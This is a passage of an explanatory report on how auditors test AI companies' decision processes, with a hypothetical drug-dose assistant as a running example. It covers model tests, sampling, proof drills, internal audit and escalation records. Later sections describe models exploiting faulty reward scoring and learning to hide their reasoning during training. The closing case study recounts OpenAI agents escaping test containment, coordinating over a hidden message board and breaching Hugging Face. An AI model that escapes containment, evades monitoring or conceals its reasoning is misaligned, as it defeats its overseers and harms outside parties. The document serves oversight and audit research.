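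AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark for chat models. No model had processed them before. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The secrecy was incomplete. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also helped to verify the enclave's software, and AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot also ran on a single graphics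 processor, while the largest models need many working together.

Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the method works, not that Gemini is safe. Even a full set of excellent scores would have been evidence only about the model. AVERI did not examine who at Google could have stopped a release after a bad result, or whether anybody had tried. Encrypting the test questions doesn't give outsiders access to that kind of information.

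### When the model stands in for the organisation

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a sound test of the model as a verdict on the company. They argue that the risk from an AI company comes from its digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together. A good score for the model can't show that the hardware and governance practices are adequate. Gomez and colleagues note that refusing every dangerous request doesn't make a model harder to steal, and that a thief who has the weights can remove its safeguards.

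A model can also do harm before any customer uses it, while engineers are trying it out on the company's own systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover internal use and decisions about safety as well as products. They expect audits as a whole to cover everything, though no single audit has to.

The New York audits show how easily vendors and readers can overstate what a test proves. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its bias audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The law only required companies to publish ratios for some groups, but when it took effect, some news outlets reported that it made companies prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist.

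Model tests also go out of date faster than audits of systems or governance, as Gomez and colleagues argue. This is partly because new attacks and new models keep appearing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual test could miss two or three of them. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

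New York's law lets an employer rely on an audit for a year. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report for 13 employers or vendors, but without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed in between. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so an audit with a recent date can describe an old tool.

Bad test results stay informative for longer than good ones. If a test shows that the May version of the drug-dose assistant gives wrong doses for children, later updates don't change that finding about the May version. But a pass in May is weak evidence about the version that hospitals use in September.

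### The case for testing anyway

Model tests depend much less on the company's account of itself than most other audit evidence does. Managers write the policies, keep the minutes and can prepare staff for interviews, but they have much less influence over how a model answers questions they haven't seen. They can still choose which version to submit, so an auditor should confirm that it is the version customers use, with the same filters.

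A test can also expose a false claim. If a company claims in its system card that a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and an auditor measures 80 percent on a comparable set, the result is evidence about the company's reporting as well as the filter. The auditor would have to look at the company's internal results to find out whether it made an honest mistake or knew the claim was false.

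The best argument for testing is that a good process can still produce a dangerous model. Suppose the drug-dose company had fixed every weakness in its sign-off rule, and the safety lead had signed all 24 releases on time. If nobody thought to test children's doses, the safety lead would still approve the faulty version in good faith. A governance auditor would find exemplary records, but a tester would find the fault by asking the model a few hundred questions about children's doses. Gomez and colleagues call model-level audits the strongest direct signal of dangerous capabilities. A fault in a model also reaches everyone who uses it, so finding one before release can protect patients in every hospital that buys the assistant.

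Bias can be just as hard to see from inside an organisation. An applicant sees only their own rejection, and a recruiter who follows the procedure sees a ranked list of names. Neither can tell that the tool selects women at 60 percent of the rate for men until somebody calculates it. New York's law has faults, but it made some employers do the calculation. The calculation does not show whether a particular employer then stopped using the tool or asked its lawyer how to avoid publishing the result. Auditors need other methods to examine decisions like these, such as reviews of how AI developers respond to warning signs in training.

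## How do auditors test whether a decision process works in practice?

Auditors test a decision process by choosing decisions an organisation has already made and reconstructing how people made them. The May release of the drug-dose assistant is useful to reconstruct because its paperwork is in order. The safety lead signed the form before hospitals received the new version, so an auditor who checked only the form would count the release as a success.

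### Following one release

The auditor first finds out who can actually decide whether a version is released. The policy gives that power to the safety lead, so the auditor compares it with the permissions in the company's deployment software. If the head of product's account can send a version to hospitals without the safety lead's approval, the software doesn't enforce the safety lead's power. The PCAOB similarly has financial auditors check whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do it effectively.

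The question also matters in organisations that use AI but don't build it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign human oversight to particular people and train them for it. Those people need to understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong, and they need enough control to act. Otherwise they are responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. In one of the paper's examples, a senior radiologist at a hospital checks the work of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. An auditor there would ask how many hours a week the radiologist has for these checks, and what happens when the radiologist wants the tool switched off.

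Next, the auditor does a walkthrough, which in PCAOB's standard means following one transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff. For the May release, the auditor would sit with the engineer who proposed the version, the tester, the safety lead and the person who deployed it. Each would show what they did and explain what the rule requires of them. PCAOB recommends asking about more than the one transaction, because the answers can reveal other kinds of transaction. The engineer might mention that urgent repairs go out without the safety lead's approval. A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. It can also be enough to judge whether the control works in practice if little is at stake, but a control that protects patients needs more testing.

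The auditor then collects records made at the time, such as the test output, the messages between the safety lead and the head of product, the minutes and the deployment log. Taking these directly from the company's systems is better than asking the safety lead for a selection. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone alters the file) to check that the company released the same version it tested. They also want auditors to read unredacted board and committee minutes to see whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent.

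It is hard to compare records with a vague rule. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. A reviewer can use the text as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a list of processes and rate how mature each one is. A list of controls would suit the May release. An auditor could break the rule that the safety lead must approve each version into statements to check: the safety lead had the final test results before signing, compared them with the company's limits, and gave a reason for approving a version that exceeded those limits. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, and Homewood and colleagues treat the question of whether the framework is good enough as a separate review.

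A signature shows only that somebody signed. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for auditors of listed companies, warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review worked. The auditor therefore has to examine what the reviewer did. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reports that in 46 of 309 audits of company accounts, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on financial controls. It lists weak testing of managers' reviews among the frequent faults.

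The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading the relevant documents, and repeating the control. To repeat the control for the May release, a qualified person would apply the company's own limits to the test results that the safety lead had on Monday. If the limits clearly required a refusal, the auditor would need to know why the safety lead approved the version on Tuesday.

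To find out, the auditor interviews the people who disagreed. Their names should be in the records, since testers sign their reports and engineers comment on each other's changes. People who left the team soon after a release are also worth interviewing. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they hadn't shared with senior managers. They also list self-censorship as a risk, so the auditor should interview people separately, without their managers present. In the May case, the tester would mention the April warning, and the auditor could then trace it. The safety lead would mention the request for a delay. The PCAOB does not accept answers like these as sufficient on their own, but the auditor can use them to work out which messages to look for.

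Finally, the auditor checks whether the company met any conditions attached to the approval, because conditions that nobody checks have little effect. Suppose the safety lead signed the approval in May on condition that engineers would fix the fault within two weeks and that the assistant would refuse questions about children's doses until they had. The auditor could use the configuration history to see whether anyone switched the refusals on, and the test records to see whether and how anyone checked the repair. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to verify that a repair deals with the cause of a problem and not only with the particular prompts that exposed it. An engineer could make the assistant answer the tester's 20 questions correctly while it still gets other questions about children's doses wrong.

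### How many cases to check

The May release shows only how the company handled that one release. To judge how a process usually works, an auditor needs more cases, and how many depends on the conclusion. The PCAOB observes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. For example, the four late signatures prove that the drug-dose company doesn't always follow its rule, but an auditor couldn't prove that it always will from any number of punctual ones.

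An auditor can still calculate how much a clean sample rules out. Suppose people break a rule in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the breach rate. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no breach.

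| Cases checked, with no breach found | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Sampling works well for routine decisions. Suppose a bank requires an employee to review every loan refusal that its model recommends, and there are 8,000 of these a year. An auditor who draws 59 at random and finds a proper review in each can report, with 95 percent confidence, that staff skipped the review in no more than about 5 percent of cases, which could still be 400 applicants. If one of the 59 lacks a proper review, the upper limit rises to about 8 percent. The auditor would then need a sample of 93 with only one such failure to bring the limit back to 5 percent.

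The calculation fails if the cases are not independent or the auditor doesn't choose them at random. The drug-dose company's late signatures all came in the last week of a quarter, so an auditor who sampled only from quieter weeks would have missed them. The PCAOB's standard treats tests spread over a longer period as stronger evidence. It also has auditors vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year so companies can't predict them. An auditor may deliberately pick decisions made under pressure, such as releases just before a sales deadline. This is a good way to find breaches, but the formula no longer gives the breach rate for the whole year.

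Sampling saves much less work when there are few decisions. An auditor would have to check 12 of the year's 24 releases to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the four late signatures. A frontier developer may make only a handful of major releases, and one bad decision could do great harm, so an auditor should examine them all.

An auditor who examines all six of a developer's major releases and finds no breach knows that the breach rate for those six is zero, but can predict little about the seventh. Even if the developer keeps making decisions in exactly the same way, its breach rate could be as high as 39 percent, according to the table. A developer with three major releases a year would need almost 20 years to reach 59 releases, and its staff and rules would have changed long before then.

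When auditors have few cases to examine, they can partly make up for it by looking for revealing ones. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching for documented occasions when a company stopped or substantially changed a release because of its safety framework. One release that the safety lead blocked when the head of product wanted it to go ahead is better evidence of the safety lead's power than five releases to which nobody objected.

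### Proof drills

Some organisations would struggle to produce the records for even one case. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, proposed a way to test this in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. In a proof drill, staff from several departments have a fixed time to reconstruct one recent decision that an AI system influenced. They assemble a short case file that an outsider can follow and check.

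Bouzoukas imagines a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints, including complaints about safety. An investigator asks why one of them received a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of its governance structure, but has no record connecting the complaint to the model's output, any human review and the final ranking. The investigator has to rely on inference and the firm's own explanation.

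The case file needs four parts:

- **What happened:** the complaint as the system received it, the system's output, any changes a person made and the action the firm took, all with timestamps.
- **The system in force:** the version of the model, its instructions and important settings on that day, and the approvals for any major changes to them.
- **What the decision relied on:** the main information that shaped the result and where it came from.
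- **Who was responsible and what followed:** the named owner for review and escalation, the checks people made, monitoring data from the period, and the reasons and approvals for any later changes.

Firms can easily overlook the need to save a model's old settings. A firm may keep every complaint and ranking but update its model each month without saving the previous settings. It could then show what the system did in March but could not explain why.

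Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some kinds of work, though the limit depends on the risk. A drill applies only when the model's output changed something of consequence, such as a complaint's priority. The firm can redact sensitive data as long as a reviewer can still trace the evidence.

A failed drill shows that the firm can't demonstrate from its records that the employee who ranked the complaint read it carefully and made the right choice. The employee may still have done so, so the failure doesn't prove that the firm treated the customer badly or hid anything. Bouzoukas wants a failure to lead to a repair, with somebody responsible for it, and another drill. A successful drill doesn't show that the decision was good, because the file may fully document a terrible one. A single success also leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the rate at which drills would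 fail. Passing a drill on a randomly chosen case every week for a year would bring the bound below 6 percent. The regulator or auditor should choose the case, since a firm that chooses its own can pick one with good records.

Bouzoukas reports no trial of the method, but it is cheap enough to try widely. It suits banks, employers and public agencies that make thousands of AI-influenced decisions and rarely have an outside audit.

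### Internal audit at AI developers

Outside auditors visit only occasionally, so employees have to do some of this work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should set up internal audit teams, which most listed companies already have. These teams check how well a company manages its risks and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to senior managers.

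Schuett places the internal audit team within the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product. The second line, such as a compliance team, helps them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in running the business. This separation matters because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how serious the risks are.

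Internal auditors can also observe decisions as people make them. Schuett notes that the pauses some developers had promised would be so costly that the people involved would have strong reasons to find their safeguards adequate, and they might complete the required checks without asking hard questions. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see if this is happening. An outsider reading the minutes six months later can't hear how quickly the chair moved on from an objection.

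Schuett concedes that staff may find an internal audit team annoying and bureaucratic, that it may delay releases, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett saw no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance or compliance with their own frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires signatories to make the board, or a similar body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks. Signatories can decide whether internal auditors should provide that assurance.

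The auditors' conclusions would depend on what they could see. Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might use into four classes, which Gomez and colleagues adopt for internal audit. Applied to the May release, they look like this:

| Class | Examples | What the auditor could learn | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | The safety lead may refuse a release | Low |
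| Procedural | Procedures, system documentation, test methods | When results should reach the safety lead | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | The head of product rejected a delay | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, test results, system logs | The version failed on children's doses | Highest |

An auditor without operational information can judge a control's design but not whether it works in practice. A company that shares its policies and procedures but refuses interviews therefore withholds the evidence that matters most for accountability.

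Gomez and colleagues treat one audit a year as the professional baseline for high-risk areas and think it suits governance best. But even in governance, rapid growth can change teams and reporting lines before the next audit. They cite Anthropic, which had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, as an example. They recommend unscheduled reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an unexpected event, though these give only limited assurance. Software can continuously check some controls, such as who has access to a model, but somebody has to check the software. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from their own work.

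Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The in-house team could keep the most sensitive material to itself. Staffing can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues call governance-level audits "insufficient on their own to assure technical safety or operational containment". A committee that follows every procedure can still approve a faulty model in good faith.

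### Rating the process and its results separately

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a tool that grades a process and its outcomes separately. They use "outcomes" mainly for what each stage of work produced, such as a dataset or a model's test scores, and less for what happened to people afterwards.

An assessor using the tool first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects. A chart shows how much responsibility each role has at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it after launch. The assessor interviews people about the stages relevant to their roles and collects data, code and documents. A scoring grid describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

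Two rows in the grid cover whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how staff do the task today gets the lowest grade for process. The system gets the lowest grade for outcome if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. A careful team could therefore score well on process and badly on outcome. The final report also gives an overall grade, with an option for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to judge.

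Kim and colleagues tried the tool on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. At a private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the tool and asked for their opinions.

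The interviews revealed problems that testing either model would have missed. Leaders at the company had pushed for the document tool "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of the housing system's intended users wanted to know how the model affected people and had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one user found it hard to remember work done long before. Auditors who rely on interviews should therefore hold them soon after the decision.

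Most of the experts thought the tool was sound and usable, but some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

The two trials are weak evidence that the tool works. Its designers ran both and developed the scoring grid partly from the first. They collected no data, model results or documentation in either trial, so they tested only the process half of the tool, not the outcome half. Kim and colleagues call their findings exploratory and think a proper test would apply the tool over several years and compare teams that use it with teams that don't.

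### Reviewing decisions made during training

The methods so far examine decisions one at a time, but some problems appear only when an auditor looks at many decisions together. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gives an example from the training of frontier models in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026).

During training, engineers often notice unwanted behaviour and respond to it. For example, they may find that a model is exploiting a faulty scoring program to earn rewards it doesn't deserve. They can repair the program and restart from an earlier point, or add training examples of better behaviour. Each response may be reasonable, but if engineers keep changing the training until the warning signs disappear, they may end up with a model that has learned not to show them while the underlying problem remains.

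Apollo Research worries most about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is planning something harmful, and it is more trustworthy if they haven't trained the model to make it look good. Engineers who see alarming reasoning might add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. Doing this once may have little effect, but doing it 30 times is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. An auditor who checked only one of the 30 decisions might find a good reason, a proper approval and a complete record, and could miss their combined effect.

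Apollo Research proposes process reviews. Whenever engineers restart a training run from an earlier point or add data partway through, the developer would record what the engineers had seen and how they responded. An outside reviewer would then read the whole log, perhaps with some details removed. Apollo Research expects developers to accept this more readily than sharing their training data, and the review could take place during training without delaying a release. It also proposes testing copies of the model saved during training and inspecting the data, both of which depend less on the developer's account.

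The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much of this intervention is too much. A reviewer could report that a developer responded to alarming reasoning 30 times but would have no standard for judging whether that was acceptable. Apollo Research acknowledges this and argues that researchers can't develop a standard until developers reveal what they do. Early process reviews would therefore gather facts without reaching the judgement an audit requires. Apollo Research also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to accept these assessments.

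### Records written for the auditor

An organisation under audit can omit or fake almost all the evidence described in this section. A developer that writes its own training log can leave out an embarrassing entry, and a safety lead can backdate a form. Executives can settle a release by phone and then hold a meeting to produce minutes. Staff in a proof drill can use the 72 hours to write an approval that nobody gave at the time.

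Timestamps expose the crudest cases. If a form is dated 3 May but the file was created on 9 May, the auditor should ask why. An approval can't have been based on test results that didn't exist when the safety lead signed. Automatic logs are better evidence than typed dates, provided the decision-makers can't edit them. The company's administrators may still be able to, so a copy should be kept outside their control. The company also has to keep the logs long enough for investigators to use them. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company's routine deletion removed important data before anyone could investigate an incident.

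A log can't show what somebody was thinking. If the safety lead opened a 60-page test report at 4:55 and signed at 5:00, the auditor can reasonably doubt that they read it. If the report was open for two hours, the safety lead may have studied it or may have left it open without reading it.

Cross-checks are harder to defeat because the auditor compares records that different people made for different purposes. The sales team at the drug-dose company doesn't write its emails for a safety auditor. If it promised hospitals the May version by a fixed date, weeks before the tests finished, the auditor should ask whether the safety lead ever had a real choice. To fake its account, the company would have to alter the emails, test records, deployment log and engineers' messages so that they all agreed. A small group could do this for one release but would find it difficult for 24.

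Interviews help if the auditor asks for details that are not in the file. People who attended a discussion can usually say who objected and what changed as a result, while people who have only read the minutes tend to repeat them. But managers can coach staff, and honest witnesses forget. The PCAOB's advice to make tests unpredictable also helps, because a company can't prepare every record and employee for questions it doesn't expect.

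Employees can write with an auditor in mind and still be honest. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A safety lead who has to write down a reason for approving a failed test may realise that there isn't a good one. The auditor's main question is whether the lead wrote the reason while the company could still have stopped the release.

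The remedies work least well when a few senior people decide in conversation and agree on what to say later, because there may be no messages to recover or logs to compare. An auditor may then have to rely on someone more junior who objected in writing before the decision and kept a copy.

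## What do escalation records reveal, and what do they leave out?

When somebody escalates a written objection, the reply is some of the best evidence of accountability for an auditor, because it shows how the organisation responded to unwelcome news from its staff. But an escalation record exists only if somebody noticed a problem, took it seriously and passed it on. An auditor who reads only these records will miss warnings that the first person to see them didn't pass on.

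### From signal to repair

A warning starts as a signal, such as an alert from monitoring software, a customer's complaint or a tester's suspicion. Somebody then triages it, judging whether it is real and how serious it is. If it is serious enough, they escalate it to a person with authority, who decides what to do. If the decision calls for a repair, somebody has to make the repair and check that it worked.

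At the drug-dose company, the tester warned in April about a fault in children's doses. The head of product refused within the hour to delay the May release, and nobody fixed the fault before then. An auditor who measured only how quickly the company answered warnings would have given it a good mark.

The time a warning takes to reach authority is still worth measuring, if the auditor chooses the right start and end points. The measurement should start when somebody first sees the problem. A company may prefer to start it when somebody opens a ticket, which could be days later. It should end when the warning reaches a person who can actually halt the activity. The drug-dose company's policy gave the safety lead that power, but the head of product made the decision, so the measurement should have continued until the head of product knew.

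Auditors can also measure the share of concerns overruled, meaning that the decision-maker refused what the person raising the concern had asked for. This share has no correct value. Managers who almost never overrule anyone may be good listeners, or staff may raise only the concerns they expect to win. If most concerns are overruled, managers may be ignoring the safety staff, or the staff may be escalating trivial matters. The auditor has to read the cases to tell which explanation applies, and should check whether one person did most of the overruling and stood to gain from the releases.

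Auditors can also count how many concerns the company closed with a reason. "No action needed" doesn't qualify, because it only restates the decision. A proper reason answers the concern, for example by showing that the tester used an old version. The person who closes a concern usually writes the record, so the auditor should ask the person who raised the concern whether they saw the reason and whether it was true.

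### Tracing forward from the alerts

Suppose the drug-dose company received 200 alerts about its assistant last year. Its written threshold requires staff to escalate any alert about an answer that could lead to a wrong dose. Forty alerts met the threshold, and staff escalated 28 of them.

| | Met the threshold | Did not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Not escalated | 12 | 160 | 172 |
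| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The company gives the auditor a file on the 28 escalations, with a name, date, decision and reason for each. The safety lead received 26 of them within a day, so the company reports that 93 percent of escalations arrived on time. The file leaves out the 12 alerts that staff should have escalated but did not, so the auditor could check every line and find nothing wrong.

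To find those 12, the auditor has to start with all 200 alerts, apply the threshold to each one and trace what happened to those that met it. Financial auditors do something similar when they check that a company has recorded all its sales. They start from the delivery notes and look for matching invoices, because an unrecorded sale has no entry in the accounts to check. The company's figures are much worse when calculated this way. Staff escalated 70 percent of the alerts they should have, and only 65 percent (26 of 40) reached the safety lead within a day.

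One person can read 200 alerts in a few days, but a large bank or AI developer may have hundreds of thousands. The auditor can then read a random sample of the alerts that staff did not escalate. In this example, a sample from the company's file of 28 escalated alerts would always miss the 12, because they are all among the other 172. A random sample of 20 from those 172 would have about a 22 percent chance of missing all 12, and a sample of 40 would have about a 4 percent chance.

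The auditor would then look for what the 12 have in common. If most of them arrived at weekends, the company may need more staff. If most of them concerned a version that the sales team had already promised to hospitals, the cause is probably more serious. The auditor would also check the severity ratings. Suppose staff rate alerts from 1 to 10 and must escalate anything rated 7 or above. If there are many sixes and hardly any sevens, somebody may be marking alerts down to avoid escalating them.

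Staff still should not escalate every alert. If the safety lead had received all 200, four out of five would have been below the threshold, and a busy person who gets that many false alarms starts to skim. Any workable triage will miss some alerts that should be escalated. It matters more whether the 12 missed alerts were the dangerous ones, and whether the company knew it was missing three in ten of those that met the threshold.

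Forward tracing can't find a signal that nobody recorded. Monitoring software produces alerts only about the activity it covers, and employees often mention odd behaviour in a chat channel without thinking of it as a warning, so the auditor should add messages, bug reports and complaints to the list of alerts before tracing anything.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them during an internal test of their hacking ability. They coordinated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with dates for what its staff noticed and did.

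| Date | Who | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Suspicious network activity came from a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders | After an outage that began late on 4 July, they found a serious compromise of an internal software service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and fixed some weaknesses |
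| 7 July | Not stated | Not stated | Resumed cybersecurity testing |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | An alert on the 19th led to evidence on the 20th that OpenAI's agents had probably been behind the breach | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

News accounts agree with these dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June. CyberScoop adds that the service failed on 4 July and that testing resumed on 7 July. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates the security incident to 5 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the alert on 19 July and the discovery a day later. All of these accounts relied heavily on OpenAI's report, so they confirm what OpenAI disclosed but cannot show that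 its account is complete.

OpenAI's most important admission is that on 5 and 6 July, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent something so unflattering. At least one team had seen the message board around 26 May, and the on-call staff had come across it on 27 June. Going by these dates, the news took roughly 40 days or more to reach the leaders who needed it.

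An auditor would want different records for each date. For May, the auditor would ask whether the team told anyone about the message board. They may have thought it was a curiosity, or reported it to somebody who closed the report. For 27 June, the auditor would need to know whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves, and whether they knew what the other team had seen a month earlier.

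The July fixes were real but partial. OpenAI dealt with the weakness its responders had found and reported it to the software's maker, but another flaw, which OpenAI did not know about, remained. Somebody then allowed testing to resume on 7 July, the day after the last fixes. That decision may be the most revealing, because a restart normally needs somebody's approval. In its account of that day, OpenAI says only that the tests resumed. An auditor would look for the approver's name and for what the responders had told that person about the message board.

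OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitoring software now checks agents' reasoning and actions across more of its research, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve a restart.

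These rules would make a future audit much easier. An auditor could take every severe alert, check the logs against the two 30-minute limits and see whether anybody paused the activity. The rules also change what staff do when they are unsure. On 27 June they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Now they would have to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test. The people who received the 27 June alert, two weeks before the main intrusion, investigated it and let the test continue.

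### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

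The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. None of the questions was about what OpenAI's staff knew or why they made their decisions.

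OpenAI set the review period at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the discovery of the breach on 19 and 20 July. The other decisions fell within the period, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and the questions were about the agents. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. Its scope also excluded confirming the claims in OpenAI's report, which the reviewers did not see before it came out. An outsider therefore can't cite the review as support for OpenAI's account of who knew what.

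OpenAI had reasons for some of these limits. According to METR, it chose the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. OpenAI was still investigating at the time, and it invited the reviewers back twice to give them more complete data. METR's staff called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgements during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

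Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but objected that the company had decided who investigated and what they saw. For an audit of accountability, the choice of questions was an even bigger limitation, because the reviewers still could not have found out who approved the restart on 7 July if they had had unlimited data on the agents.

US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September to ask why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused the reviewers anything they requested. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal described the period as a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the last seven, so his description is roughly accurate.

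Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board, had learned of the breaches. In its first public statement on the incident, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings, but did not say whether the committee had heard anything in May or June. The letter requested any recommendations from the committee that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out. With the answers, an auditor could work out how long the warning took to reach the committee and how often the company overruled it.

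### Judging the decisions without hindsight

Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. This hindsight bias is a serious problem for anyone judging the decision on 27 June. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. They investigated the alert and traced it to its source, and in a test of hacking ability they would have expected some activity that looked like hacking. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, so a shared message board was a sign that the isolation had failed, whatever the agents were using it for. Whether the staff should have recognised this depends on what information they had at the time.

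An auditor would first have to reconstruct what information the on-call staff had available at the time. The file should contain the alert as it appeared that day, the staff's instructions, any earlier reports they could have found, and the messages they exchanged. It should leave out everything learned later, including the name Hugging Face. The auditor would also need to know what stopping the test would have cost and who would have had to approve it. If an on-call engineer had to wake a vice president to stop an expensive test, that would partly explain the decision.

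The costs determine how sure the staff needed to be before pausing. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would have cost $20,000 and an escape would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent an escape is above 20,000/10,000,000, or 0.2 percent. The gap between the two costs is often large, so somebody can be right to think an escape unlikely and still wrong to let the test run. The auditor should ask what probability was reasonable on 27 June, not what it looks like now.

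Judging the staff's decision requires a record of similar alerts. If they had seen 50 alerts like it during earlier tests and all 50 had been harmless, their decision looks much better than if they had never seen one before. Blumenthal's letter cites an article in Time in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. An auditor would need that list and a record of the alerts that proved harmless, because a list of incidents alone would make every alert look dangerous.

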